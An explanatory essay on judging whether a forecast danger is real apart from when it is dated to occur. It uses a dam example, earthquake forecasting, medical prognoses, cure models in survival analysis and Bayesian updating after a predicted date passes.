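# Is the danger real, and when will it come? Judging a risk apart from its forecast dates

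## What a warning says about whether and when

People who warn of a future harm usually claim both that it will happen and that it will happen by some date. A doctor may expect a tumour to return within five years, or an economist may expect a crash before the next election. The two claims rest on partly different evidence, and either can be right while the other is wrong. Statisticians and risk analysts use a few terms to distinguish them, and knowing these terms makes most arguments about failed predictions easier to follow.

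In a hypothetical case, an engineer finds a fault in the rock beneath a dam. The engineer reports a 70% chance that the fault will break the dam within 20 years, spread evenly at 3.5% for each year, and a 30% chance that it never will.

### The parts of a warning

A full warning states what the event is, how likely it is to happen at all, when it could happen, how bad it would be, and what conditions all this depends on. Here, the event is the dam breaking, and the chance that it happens at all is 70%. It could happen at any point in the next 20 years, with no year likelier than another. How bad it would be depends on who lives in the valley. The engineer assumes that nobody repairs the fault and that the reservoir stays full.

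Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of risk analysis, defined a risk by three questions, none of them about timing: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Haimes proposed a fourth in 2009, "Over what time frame?" In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues argue that this question needs two answers: the period during which the event might occur, and how long after the event the analyst keeps counting the damage. They use the example of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The count of excess deaths rises from 534 to 1,654 as the period after the storm lengthens. A longer period of exposure would also include more such storms. An estimate of the risk from hurricanes therefore has no definite size if neither period is stated.

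Emergency services already describe the likelihood and timing of an event separately in their warnings. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard format for public alerts, has separate fields for the event, its urgency (the time available to prepare), its severity and its certainty. A sender marks certainty as "Likely" at a probability of 50% or more and as "Possible" below that, according to *CAP Alert Elements*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization. Urgency can be marked "Unknown", so an official can send a valid alert for an event that is likely and severe but whose timing nobody knows.

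The conditions are easy to leave out because the person giving the warning takes them for granted. But they matter later, because if the owner lowers the water, the engineer's 70% no longer applies to this dam, and its survival is poor evidence about whether 70% was right.

### Eventual probability and timing

The chance that the event happens at all within a stated long horizon is its eventual probability, written π. For the dam, π is 0.7. The timing distribution is the spread of probability over dates, given that the event does happen, and F(t) is the share of it that falls by time t. The engineer spreads the probability evenly over 20 years, so F(10) is one half and F(20) is 1. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the event has happened by any particular time:

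P(event by t) = π × F(t)

For the dam at ten years, this is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. A dated forecast is a statement that an event will happen by or within a stated time, with or without a probability.

A warning needs a time horizon because many events become nearly certain over a long enough period. The United States Geological Survey's public page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles region within 30 years. If the rate stayed constant, the chance would be about 95% within a century. Saying that such an earthquake "will happen eventually" therefore gives residents almost no useful information.

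The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. For the dam, it is 3.5% in the first year and 5.4% in the eleventh, because the same 3.5 percentage points are then divided by the 65% chance that the dam is still standing. Some dangers have a rate per use, with no natural rate per year. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that analysts compute the probability of a failure "per time unit or per operation". If an anaesthetic kills one patient in so many thousand, estimating when a death will occur at a hospital requires knowing how many operations the hospital will perform over time.

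The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For the dam it falls a little after year 14, when 3.5% a year adds up to 50%. The midpoint of the timing distribution is earlier, at year 10, because that distribution assumes the dam will break. A forecaster whose π is below one half has no median date, but may still have a very definite view of when the event would happen if it did. Anyone who compares forecasters by their median dates should first check whether each date is the median defined here or the midpoint of the timing distribution.

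Because the chance by a given date is a product, the product alone cannot reveal its factors. The engineer's forecast gives 35% within ten years. So do these others:

| Forecast for the dam | π | F(10) | Broken by year 10 | Broken by year 20 | Broken by year 50 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's: 70% in all, spread evenly over 20 years | 0.70 | 0.50 | 35% | 70% | 70% | Year 14 |
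| It breaks within ten years or never | 0.35 | 1.00 | 35% | 35% | 35% | None |
| It is certain to break in the end, at a constant 4.2% a year | 1.00 | 0.35 | 35% | 58% | 88% | Year 16 |

The three forecasts call for different actions. If the dam will break within ten years or never, the authorities could move people out of the valley for a decade and then bring them home. If the chance of a break is a constant 4.2% a year, waiting never makes it safer to return, and the only solution is to build a new dam or empty the reservoir. The forecasts also differ in what the owner should believe after ten years without a break. Yet three advisers who held these views would all give the same chance of a break in the next ten years, so they would appear to agree.

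Medical statisticians face this problem when a treatment may have cured some patients. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set out the standard model, in which the share of patients who have had the event by time t is p × F₀(t). Here p, which they write as π, is the share of patients who are not cured, and F₀ is the timing distribution among those patients. A patient who has not relapsed when the study stops is a censored case, because the date of the relapse, if there is one, is unknown. If the study stops too early, cured patients and those who have yet to relapse are "observationally indistinguishable", as Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put it, and nobody can estimate the cured share without further assumptions. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), follow-up is long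 enough if it reaches the latest time at which an uncured patient might still have the event. The equivalent time for the engineer's dam is 20 years.

The tutorial illustrates the difference with data from one arm of a leukaemia trial that ran for about seven years. In the full data, the curve of patients free of relapse, death or treatment failure is flat for more than a year at the end, which suggests that those who remain are mostly safe. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling, and a reader could not tell whether it would level off or continue to zero. They also cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date, in which the early estimates of mean survival were sometimes far from the later ones, in unpredictable directions.

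A trial has hundreds of patients, and with enough patients and enough time, a plateau appears. But there is only one dam, and its record is a single censored case until it breaks, so π and F have to be estimated from something other than its own history.

The chance of an event and its timing can also change separately. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects* (Li, Lanners and Engelhard, 2026) describes immunotherapy for early melanoma, which may bring lasting remission to some patients and only delay recurrence in others. A treatment can even make an event less likely but earlier when it does happen. Suppose the dam's owner pumps cement into the fault. This cuts the chance of a break from 70% to 40%, but any break now comes within the first eight years, with the chance spread evenly over them. After four years, the chance that the dam has broken is 20% with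 the cement and 14% without it, so an inspector who compared many such dams then would conclude that the repair did harm. After 20 years, the chance is 40% with the cement and 70% without it.

### Two senses of "the risk is real"

"The risk is real" can mean that a working mechanism exists. For example, water can get into a fault and carry away enough material to bring down a dam. The phrase can also mean that the probability is high enough to matter. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the source causes actual harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

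Neither sense implies the other. A geologist can prove by drilling that a fault exists and still have little idea whether the chance of a break is 70% or 0.7%. Kaplan and Garrick hold that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, so showing that a danger is possible does not show how large the risk is. A probability can also be well founded even if the mechanism is poorly understood. USGS derives most of its long-term earthquake probabilities from the average rate of past earthquakes, which requires a catalogue of those earthquakes but no theory of why faults slip.

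How probable an event must be before it warrants action depends on how bad it would be and what it would cost to prevent, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about that threshold. Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to compare risks by multiplying probability by damage, since this treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products match. Paté-Cornell adds that an average is not enough for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the extremes. Much of the disagreement over whether a danger is "real" seems to arise because one side defends the mechanism while the other attacks the probability.

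### How seismologists divide the question

Seismologists have had to be strict about this, since they know a great deal about where large earthquakes happen and very little about when. The clearest statement comes from an international commission that the Italian government set up after an earthquake struck the city of L'Aquila in 2009. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, distinguish these kinds of statement:

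- A hazard assessment estimates how strongly the ground at a site may shake over a long period, usually several decades or more. The Italian map gives, for each place, the ground acceleration that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Engineers write building codes from such maps.
- A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, that an earthquake in a stated range of magnitudes will occur in a stated region and period. It may rest on long-run rates alone, or change from day to day as new tremors arrive.
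- A prediction is a yes-or-no alarm: an earthquake of this size will happen here, in this period. If none does, it was a false alarm. If one strikes where nobody had raised an alarm, that is a failure to predict.

(The word "hazard" is a nuisance here. For Kaplan and Garrick it is a source of danger with no probability attached; on a seismic map it comes with a probability; and a hazard rate is a probability per unit of time. USGS, for its part, mostly keeps "forecast" for aftershocks and calls the long-term figures "probabilities".)

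A forecast can be turned into a prediction by choosing a threshold and raising the alarm whenever the probability exceeds it. Jordan and colleagues explain that this works badly for large earthquakes because the probability may rise by orders of magnitude over a few days and still stay under 1% a day. Nearly every alarm is false if the threshold is low, and nearly every earthquake is missed if it is high. The alarm also gives less information than the forecast, since probabilities of 0.9% and 0.01% may both come out as "no alarm".

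Italy's 2004 national hazard model placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones. Small tremors became more frequent there from January 2009, and a local technician, G. Giuliani, issued predictions based on radon measurements. At least two of them, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. Officials replied that no validated method of prediction existed and that the chance of a much larger earthquake remained small. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. The commission found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of it. A resident would have been wrong to take the false alarms as evidence against the danger. The hazard model, although it gave no date, was a better guide to whether a house needed strengthening.

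### Why a date can pass without the event

Suppose that 20 years go by and the dam still stands. There are four possible explanations.

The danger may never have been real. Perhaps the engineer misread the survey and there was no fault. Or perhaps the fault was there but was never going to break this dam, an outcome the engineer gave a 30% chance. The second case doesn't count against the forecast, though the people who paid for the inspection will think it does.

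The event may be late, as it would be if the fault were widening more slowly than the engineer thought and the dam failed in year 26. In that case, the years without a failure offer little reassurance. Paté-Cornell recalls the crew of the BP well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. After several near misses, they hoped that because no catastrophe had happened yet, none would happen on their watch.

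Somebody may have averted it, by sealing the fault or keeping the water low, perhaps because of the engineer's report.

A warning can also define the event so loosely that nobody can tell whether it happened. If the engineer had warned only of "serious trouble at the dam", one party could count a leak in year 12 as a success for the warning and the other could count it as a failure. Vague wording can also make a prediction certain to come true. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which will always come true. PreventionWeb's *Nobody can predict earthquakes, but we can forecast them. Here’s how* identifies "sooner or later" as a typical phrase in earthquake predictions, and that phrase sets no date by which the earthquake must happen.

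If an engineer warns that a dam will break and it is still standing, it may never have been in danger, it may be about to break, or someone may have quietly repaired it. These cases can look the same from outside. The Spinoff's *Severe weather warnings aren’t predictions* (2026), an opinion piece published after many places in New Zealand escaped the worst of Cyclone Vaianu, correctly argues that the absence of disaster does not prove that there was no risk. But people whose warnings were baseless can make the same argument. Telling the explanations apart takes other evidence, such as a new survey of the rock, the owner's maintenance records and the exact wording of the original report. The engineer can make this much easier by writing down at the start what would count as a break, when it should happen by, and which repairs the forecast assumes won't be made.

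## How evidence for a danger can be independent of its date

Someone who thinks a dam will break but won't say when usually argues in three steps. People argue the same way about earthquakes, public debt and artificial intelligence.

1. There is evidence of a process that leads to harm.
2. Where the process ends does not depend on how fast it runs.
3. Nothing will stop it first.

If all three premises are true, the harm will come eventually, and an adviser who gets the date wrong can still be right about the danger. But a claim without a date is hard to test. There is often good evidence for the first premise. The second holds only for some dangers, and the third gets weaker the longer the process takes.

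### Certain deaths and poor dates

Terminal illness meets all three premises about as well as anything does. The disease is visible, it kills whether it advances quickly or slowly, and by this stage treatment can rarely stop it. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, measured how accurately doctors predict when such patients will die. They studied the patients admitted to five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago over 130 consecutive days in 1996. When a hospice reported an admission, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had little reason to soften them.

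The survey covered 504 patients. By June 1999 the researchers had dates of death for 486 of them (96%). The other 18 had no recorded date but were not necessarily alive. Doctors had declined to make a prediction for another 18, which left 468 patients and 343 doctors. Half of the patients died within 24 days.

| What counts as an accurate estimate | Accurate | Patient died too early for it | Patient died too late for it |
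|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lived 0.67 to 1.33 times as long as predicted | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Patient lived 0.5 to 2 times as long as predicted | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Patient died within a month of the predicted date | 42% | 46% | 13% |

On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. This figure exaggerates the typical error because short survival times can produce very large ratios. For example, a doctor who gives 30 days to a patient who dies after two is wrong by a factor of 15. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* lists the same study's medians as 77 days predicted and 24 days actual. But 117 patients died before the researchers could obtain an estimate, and including them would probably have made the doctors look even more optimistic. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the estimates contained only a little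 information about timing.

Doctors who had known the patient longer were more likely to get the estimate wrong, although the doctors with the most years of practice did better than the rest. Across 17 studies and 4,511 estimates, the systematic review found that most median errors were optimistic, but they ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long.

Some of the trouble comes from asking for a single date. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists about 102 people with incurable cancer. For each person, the specialists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. These ranges were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of the patients died before the point that the specialists expected 90% to reach. A doctor can therefore estimate the range of survival times well and still be unable to say when a particular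 patient will die.

None of these errors was a reason to doubt that the patients were dying. But the doctors were confident because they had a long record of other patients with the same diseases. Someone who warns of an event with no such record has to defend each premise on its own.

### When the outcome depends on the speed

Strain building up on a locked fault is evidence that an earthquake will come, even if we don't know when. The plates on either side keep moving, so the strain has to be released at some point. A geologist who overestimates the speed of the plates will expect the earthquake too soon, but the reason for expecting one still holds.

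The premise fails if one model supplies both the event and the date. Suppose a second engineer has never surveyed the rock under the dam and has only a record of water leaking through it. The leak was one litre a second at the start and has been doubling every two years. At 64 litres a second it would wash out the foundations, so the engineer predicts a break after six doublings, in year 12. In year 12 the dam is standing. What the owner should now think depends on the leak:

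- If it has reached 16 litres a second, it has been doubling every three years. The engineer had the right kind of growth and the wrong rate, and the corrected date is year 18.
- If it rose to eight litres and has stayed there for several years, the growth has stopped. The growth was the engineer's only reason for expecting a break, so the missed date has removed the case for the danger as well.

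The first engineer, who found the fault by surveying the rock, has stronger evidence, because the survey would still show a fault even if every estimate of the date were wrong. When someone claims to be sure of an event and unsure only of its date, we can test this by asking what evidence would remain without the calculation that produced the date. The second engineer would have almost none.

Speed can also determine whether any harm occurs. A dam's spillway may carry off a week of heavy rain, while the same amount of rain in one day sends water over the top of the dam. Someone who knows only how much rain is coming cannot tell whether the dam is in danger. In this case the timing is part of the evidence for the event, so premise 2 is false.

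### What a longer wait changes

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three for slow dangers, because a later date leaves more time for repair, adaptation or a change of course. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fault would break the dam if everyone left it alone, and that the break would come after a set number of years. Each year, the owner may or may not get round to repairing it. The eventual probability then depends on the length of the wait:

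| Years until the fault would break the dam | Chance of a break if the owner has a 5% chance of repairing it each year | Chance of a break if the owner has a 1% chance of repairing it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 63% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% |
| 40 | 9% | 47% |

If there is a 5% chance of repair each year, moving the break from year 10 to year 40 cuts the probability that it ever happens from 42% to 9%. In this case, an engineer who mistakenly forecast year 10 instead of year 40 also overstated the danger by a factor of more than four.

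But the chance of repair may depend on the date, because owners put off expensive work when the danger looks remote. A later date then reduces the danger only if owners use the extra time to make repairs. If this owner relaxes because the break is forecast to be 40 years away, and the yearly chance of repair drops from 5% to 1%, the eventual probability of a break is 47%. That is higher than if the break were due in ten years and the yearly chance of repair stayed at 5%.

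The wait also changes how much harm a break would do. Over 40 years, the authorities could reduce the harm by installing sirens and moving the nearest houses, or increase it by letting a town grow in the valley. If the town grew, a late break would be far worse than an early one, even if it were also less likely.

In medicine, patients often die of another cause before the disease being treated can kill them. Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, followed 531 patients with follicular lymphoma, a usually slow-growing cancer, for a median of 15.5 years after they entered a treatment trial. Of the 171 who died, only 71 died of lymphoma. Most of the others died of something else, including 34 who died of a second cancer. The typical patient was about 54 at the start, so a relapse that would have taken 50 years posed almost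 no threat. Shadman and colleagues accordingly define a cure as having no chance of recurrence "during a patient's expected lifespan", so a patient can count as cured even if the cancer would have returned after that.

### Cure models

The statistical model that separates "whether" from "when" grew out of cancer research. In 1949 J. W. Boag, working with records from several English treatment centres, noticed that the survival times of patients who died of cancer followed a regular pattern, while another group remained alive and free of symptoms years later. According to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024), he proposed that treatment permanently cures a proportion of patients and that the rest are liable to die of cancer "if they do not previously die from other causes", a condition that builds premise 3 into the model.

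Berkson and Gage developed the model further in 1952, and Farewell published an influential version in 1982. Sy and Taylor (2000) call the part that estimates π the incidence and the part that estimates F the latency. A statistician fits both parts to the same data but gets a separate estimate for each, so a patient characteristic can affect one without affecting the other. Shadman and colleagues, for example, estimated that treatment had cured 55% of the lymphoma patients with normal levels of a blood protein called β2 microglobulin and 31% of those with high levels. These percentages estimate whether the disease returns, not how soon it returns in patients who relapse.

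Boag tried his model on 121 women with breast cancer. In a modern analysis of his data, Maller and colleagues estimated that 30% of the women were cured, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. Deaths from the disease almost stopped after 90 months, but one woman died at about 121 months. Her death shows why it is risky to declare the survivors safe as soon as the survival curve looks flat.

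Statisticians have since used cure models to study whether and when borrowers default, machines fail and released prisoners are arrested again. But the model only estimates the size of the group that will never have the event, and gives little reason to believe that such a group exists. Sy and Taylor recommend cure models where there is good scientific or empirical evidence of such a group, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues tell statisticians to ask clinicians whether one exists before looking at a curve.

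### Telling "never" from "late"

Suppose 1,000 patients finish a treatment and 50 of them relapse in each of the next three years. One doctor believes that 30% of the patients will relapse, spread evenly over six years, and that the treatment has cured the rest. Another believes that the treatment has cured nobody and that all 1,000 will relapse, spread evenly over 20 years. Both doctors expect 15% of the patients to have relapsed by the end of year 3, since 0.30 × 3/6 and 1.00 × 3/20 both equal 0.15.

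| Doctor's view | π | Relapses by year 3 | By year 6 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse within six years or never | 0.30 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Everyone relapses within 20 years | 1.00 | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |

The two forecasts are the same for every month of the first six years, so data from those years can't support one over the other, however many patients are enrolled. In year 7 the first doctor expects no relapses and the second expects 50, so the relapses recorded that year will soon settle the question.

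After three years, every value of π from 0.15 to 1 is consistent with the data, because one can set F(3) to 0.15/π and assume that the remaining relapses come later. The early data therefore give only a minimum for the eventual probability. A statistician can get a single answer by assuming a shape for F, such as the lognormal curve that Boag used, but the answer depends on how that shape continues beyond the data. Maller and colleagues note that in such cases a wide range of parameter values fits almost equally well, so the estimates are imprecise.

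*Assessing the impact of adjuvant therapy on cure rate* used simulated breast cancer trials to show that even when a very small p-value gives strong evidence that a treatment works, researchers cannot tell from it whether the treatment cured more patients or only delayed their relapses. Methods that can distinguish the two often need large data sets and long follow-up.

The rule that follow-up must reach the last possible relapse comes from Maller and Zhou, two statisticians writing in the 1990s. Here that means six years for the first doctor and 20 for the second. The required length depends on F, which is what the doctors disagree about. To deal with this difficulty, Maller and Zhou devised tests that use the data to judge whether follow-up was long enough. The tests assume that it was too short unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, so the burden of proof is on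 whoever says "never".

One version of the test compares the quiet period at the end of a study with an equally long period just before it. In the leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analysed, the last relapse, death or treatment failure came 4.6 years after the patient entered the trial, and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years, leaving a quiet period of about 2.7 years. They counted 19 events in the 2.7 years up to and including the last event. The test required at least ten, so they concluded that follow-up had been sufficient. The reasoning is that if events had still been occurring at close to the earlier rate, some would have shown up in the quiet period.

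The tests can go wrong. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found in simulations that one of them makes false rejections well above its stated rate, especially when follow-up is longer. Judging by eye is no safer, since it can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share, as *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns. No test can detect a second wave of relapses that begins after the study ends.

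Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found a misleading plateau in a study of 48 transplant patients. When they cut the data off at one year, both the curve and the quantitative check supported the existence of a cured group, but this support disappeared when they used all 1.6 years of data. They suspect that a change in reporting was part of the reason, because the hospital stopped actively following the patients after a year. A period with few recorded events may therefore reflect only a lack of monitoring.

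Doctors often call a cancer patient cured after five years without a relapse, but some cancers can return later than that. For one type of inoperable oesophageal cancer, *Quantifying statistical cure in unresectable locally advanced esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* estimated from American registry data that only about 40% of five-year survivors were cured. Among nine-year survivors, the figure passed 80%.

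Doctors long regarded advanced follicular lymphoma as incurable because trials kept recording late relapses. Shadman and colleagues followed a trial in which the disease progressed in 6.8% of patients a year during the first five years, but in only 0.6% a year after year 15. They estimate that 42% of the patients were cured (confidence interval 33% to 52%). The trial did not require scans after year 7, so some relapses may have gone unnoticed, but even if half of those after year 10 were missed, the estimate would still be 34%.

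Unlike the lymphoma, which had looked incurable at five years, breast cancer that responds to oestrogen can look cured at that point and still return. *Reductions in recurrence in women with early breast cancer entering clinical trials* cites earlier work on women who were free of disease after five years of hormone treatment. Cancer continued to appear in other parts of their bodies at a fairly constant rate for at least another 15 years. Even among women with small tumours and no affected lymph nodes, the 20-year risk was 13%. Danish records show that the danger persists for up to 32 years after diagnosis.

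## How belief should change when a predicted date passes

Suppose the engineer's dam is still standing ten years into the 20-year forecast. If 70% was a fair estimate at the start, the chance that the fault will ever break the dam is now 54%. The owner would be wrong to conclude that the fault was harmless, and the engineer would be wrong to reply that nothing has changed because the 20 years aren't over.

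### The updating formula

Imagine 1,000 dams with the same fault and the same forecast. The fault will break 35 of them a year for 20 years, 700 in all, and will never break the other 300. After ten years, 350 dams have broken. Of the 650 still standing, 350 will break later and 300 never will. An owner can't tell which group a standing dam belongs to, so the chance that it will break is 350 out of 650, or 54%.

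The same count works for any forecast. By time t, a share πF(t) of the dams has broken, which leaves 1 − πF(t) standing. The dams that have yet to break make up π(1 − F(t)) of the original number. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the new eventual probability:

new π = π(1 − F(t)) / (1 − πF(t))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the evidence here is that nothing has happened. It is easier to use with odds, which are the chance that the event will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

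new odds = old odds × (1 − F(t))

The engineer's odds were 7 to 3. Half of the timing distribution has passed, so the odds are now 3.5 to 3, which again gives a probability of 54%. The only fact we need about the timing distribution is how much of it still lies ahead.

The formula also shows what would have happened to the other two forecasts that gave the dam a 35% chance of breaking within ten years:

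| Forecast for the dam | Chance of a break at all, at the start | Chance of a break at all, after ten quiet years | Chance of a break in the next ten years, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in all, spread evenly over 20 years | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| Within ten years or never | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Certain in the end, at a constant 4.2% a year | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Three advisers who seemed to agree now disagree. The adviser who was certain of a break is still certain, because when π is 1 the formula gives 1 as long as any of the timing distribution lies ahead. Quiet years can never lower the probability for someone who is certain of a danger and sets no deadline for it, which is a good reason not to set π at exactly 1.

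The formula assumes that the owner would have noticed a break and that nobody has altered the dam. It also requires the π and F that the forecaster held at the start, since anyone can later choose a timing distribution that puts little weight on the years that have passed.

### A letter that may be in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same problem using the example of a search for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find them empty.

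| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, you should lose hope of finding the letter in the desk and yet expect more from the next drawer. Suppose the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers in the desk and two outside it. Each empty drawer removes one place from the desk and none from outside. After four empty drawers, six places remain, four of them in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 8/10 to 4/6, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/6. After seven, only one drawer and the two outside places remain, so both chances are 1/3.

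Falk and colleagues also give the example of police who search a neighbourhood, house by house, for an escaped prisoner. The police are right to grow more alert after each empty house, even as they become less sure that he is in the neighbourhood at all.

The same is true of the dam. If it holds for the first ten years, the chance that it will ever break falls from 70% to 54%, while the chance that it will break in the coming year rises from 3.5% to 5.4%. At the start of year 20, both are about 10%. So after ten years without a break, an owner who believes the engineer's forecast should be a little less sure that the fault is dangerous, but more worried about the next year.

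The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises because fewer drawers remain. Falk and colleagues contrast this with an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. After four failures, the chance that the letter is in her desk is 70% and the chance that her next try will find it is 8.8%. After seven, both chances have fallen, to 61% and 7.6%. Similarly, if a danger may not exist but would have a constant hazard rate if it did, a quiet period makes it less likely both to exist and to strike soon. Someone who claims that a danger is getting closer because it hasn't struck yet therefore needs a reason to think that it can strike only within a limited period.

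Searchers also miss things. If you overlook the letter one time in five when you open the drawer that holds it, seven empty drawers leave a 55% chance that it is in the desk, rather than 33%. Similarly, years without visible trouble are weaker evidence against a danger that could begin unnoticed, such as water slowly hollowing out the inside of the dam.

The rising short-term chance can mislead people in another way. *The Bomb Party Probability Illusion* (Ayton, 2011) used a scene from a Graham Greene novel in which a host invites six guests to pull a Christmas cracker each. Five of the crackers contain large cheques and one contains a bomb. When Ayton asked 77 psychology students which place in the queue gave the best chance of survival, 48% chose the first and 19% the last. Only 23% correctly answered that all the places are equally safe. If the first cracker is harmless, the next guest's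 risk rises from one in six to one in five, but this is exactly offset by the chance that the bomb goes off earlier, leaving everyone still waiting safe.

For the same reason, the dam's rising hazard rate doesn't make the later years more dangerous, since at the start each of the 20 years has the same chance of a break.

### How people answer

Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 at university and 25 in their last years of school. Some problems were about the desk and the others about a bus. In the bus problem, a tourist reaches a stop at 11.30 pm and doesn't know whether the buses are still running. There is a 60% chance that they are, in which case one is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute periods before midnight. If none has come by 11.55, the chance that one will come has fallen to 20%.

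Each student answered one question about the whole search or wait and another about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Of the 61 students, 35 judged that the long-term chance fell and 27 judged that the short-term chance rose. Only 12 got both directions right. None of the students who had to give numbers got all three right for either kind of question.

Two mistakes accounted for 81 of the 122 answers. In 43, the student kept the long-term chance at its starting value. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" This reasoning implies an 80% chance of finding the letter in the last drawer once the others have turned up empty. In the other 38, the student kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%, so the chance for the desk fell by ten points with every empty drawer, to 40% after four and 10% after seven.

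People can change their belief too little or too much when a predicted date passes. An engineer who still says 70% after ten quiet years is ignoring the evidence. A critic who subtracts the "expired" 35% and arrives at 35% is overreacting. Of the original 1,000 dams, 350 are still going to break, but the critic divides that number by 1,000 when only 650 dams are still standing.

Falk and colleagues suspect that many of the students thought of the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. The students had all taken introductory statistics, where they learned that past coin tosses don't help predict the next one. Several compared the search to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. But the search is different, because finding a drawer empty gives the searcher information about where the letter is.

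The problem became much easier when the letter was certain to be in one of ten drawers, two of which were locked and could not be opened. The numbers were the same as before. Of 54 new students, 18 gave fully correct answers. In a further group of 109 in Jerusalem, 44% solved the long-term question and 67% the short-term one. All 163 students then tried the original bus problem, and none solved it.

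Fox and Levav offer a likely explanation in *Partition–Edit–Count*. They report evidence that people judge this kind of probability by dividing the possibilities into interchangeable cases, crossing out those the evidence excludes, and counting the rest. This method gives the right answer with ten drawers in view. At the bus stop, people can count six time slots, but nothing they can see represents the possibility that the buses have stopped running. A forecast with dates has the same problem, because a calendar shows every year in which the event could happen but has no entry for "never".

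Teigen and Keren (2007), in *Waiting for the bus*, found a similar error across 16 versions of a simpler problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits for ten minutes, but no bus comes. When asked for the chance that he will still catch it, most people said 10% or 90%. The correct answer is 50%, because the wait has ruled out the 80% of days on which the bus would have come by now, and the two remaining possibilities were equally likely from the start.

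People who answer 10% seem to be repeating the original share of very late buses. Psychologists more often find that people neglect such background frequencies, but here people rely on them and ignore the ten minutes that have passed. With forecast dates too, someone who at first gave a late date only a small chance may have to give it a much larger one once the early dates have passed.

These were written puzzles about letters and buses, and people might reason differently about an event they fear, as Falk and colleagues themselves suggested. The students in Ayton's studies did no better when the puzzle involved a bomb, but they were in no real danger.

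### Healthy relatives of people with an inherited disease

Professionals also sometimes quote the starting probability long after it stops being correct. A mutation in a gene called C9orf72 can cause frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. *Age-based risk estimates for C9orf72RE-related diseases* (de Vienne and de Vienne, 2026) points out that genetic counsellors often give this figure to the children whatever their age. But symptoms usually begin at around 58, so a carrier's child who is still healthy at 70 has probably not inherited the mutation.

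De Vienne and de Vienne estimated the timing of onset from 1,146 carriers who had fallen ill at ages from 25 to 83, then applied the formula above with π set at 50%. By their figures, the chance that a carrier's healthy child has the mutation falls to 27% at age 60 and 6% at 70. The child's continued health also lowers the risk for the next generation. If the child is healthy at 70, a healthy grandchild of 45 has a 2.5% chance of carrying the mutation, compared with the 25% that counsellors would usually quote.

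The chance of falling ill within the next ten years, by contrast, rises to 26% at age 55, then falls to 5.5% at 70 and zero at 80. Like someone searching the desk, a child who stays healthy up to 55 has less and less reason to expect the disease at all, but more and more reason to expect it soon. After 55, the chance of ever falling ill and the chance of falling ill soon both decline, because most carriers of that age would already be ill.

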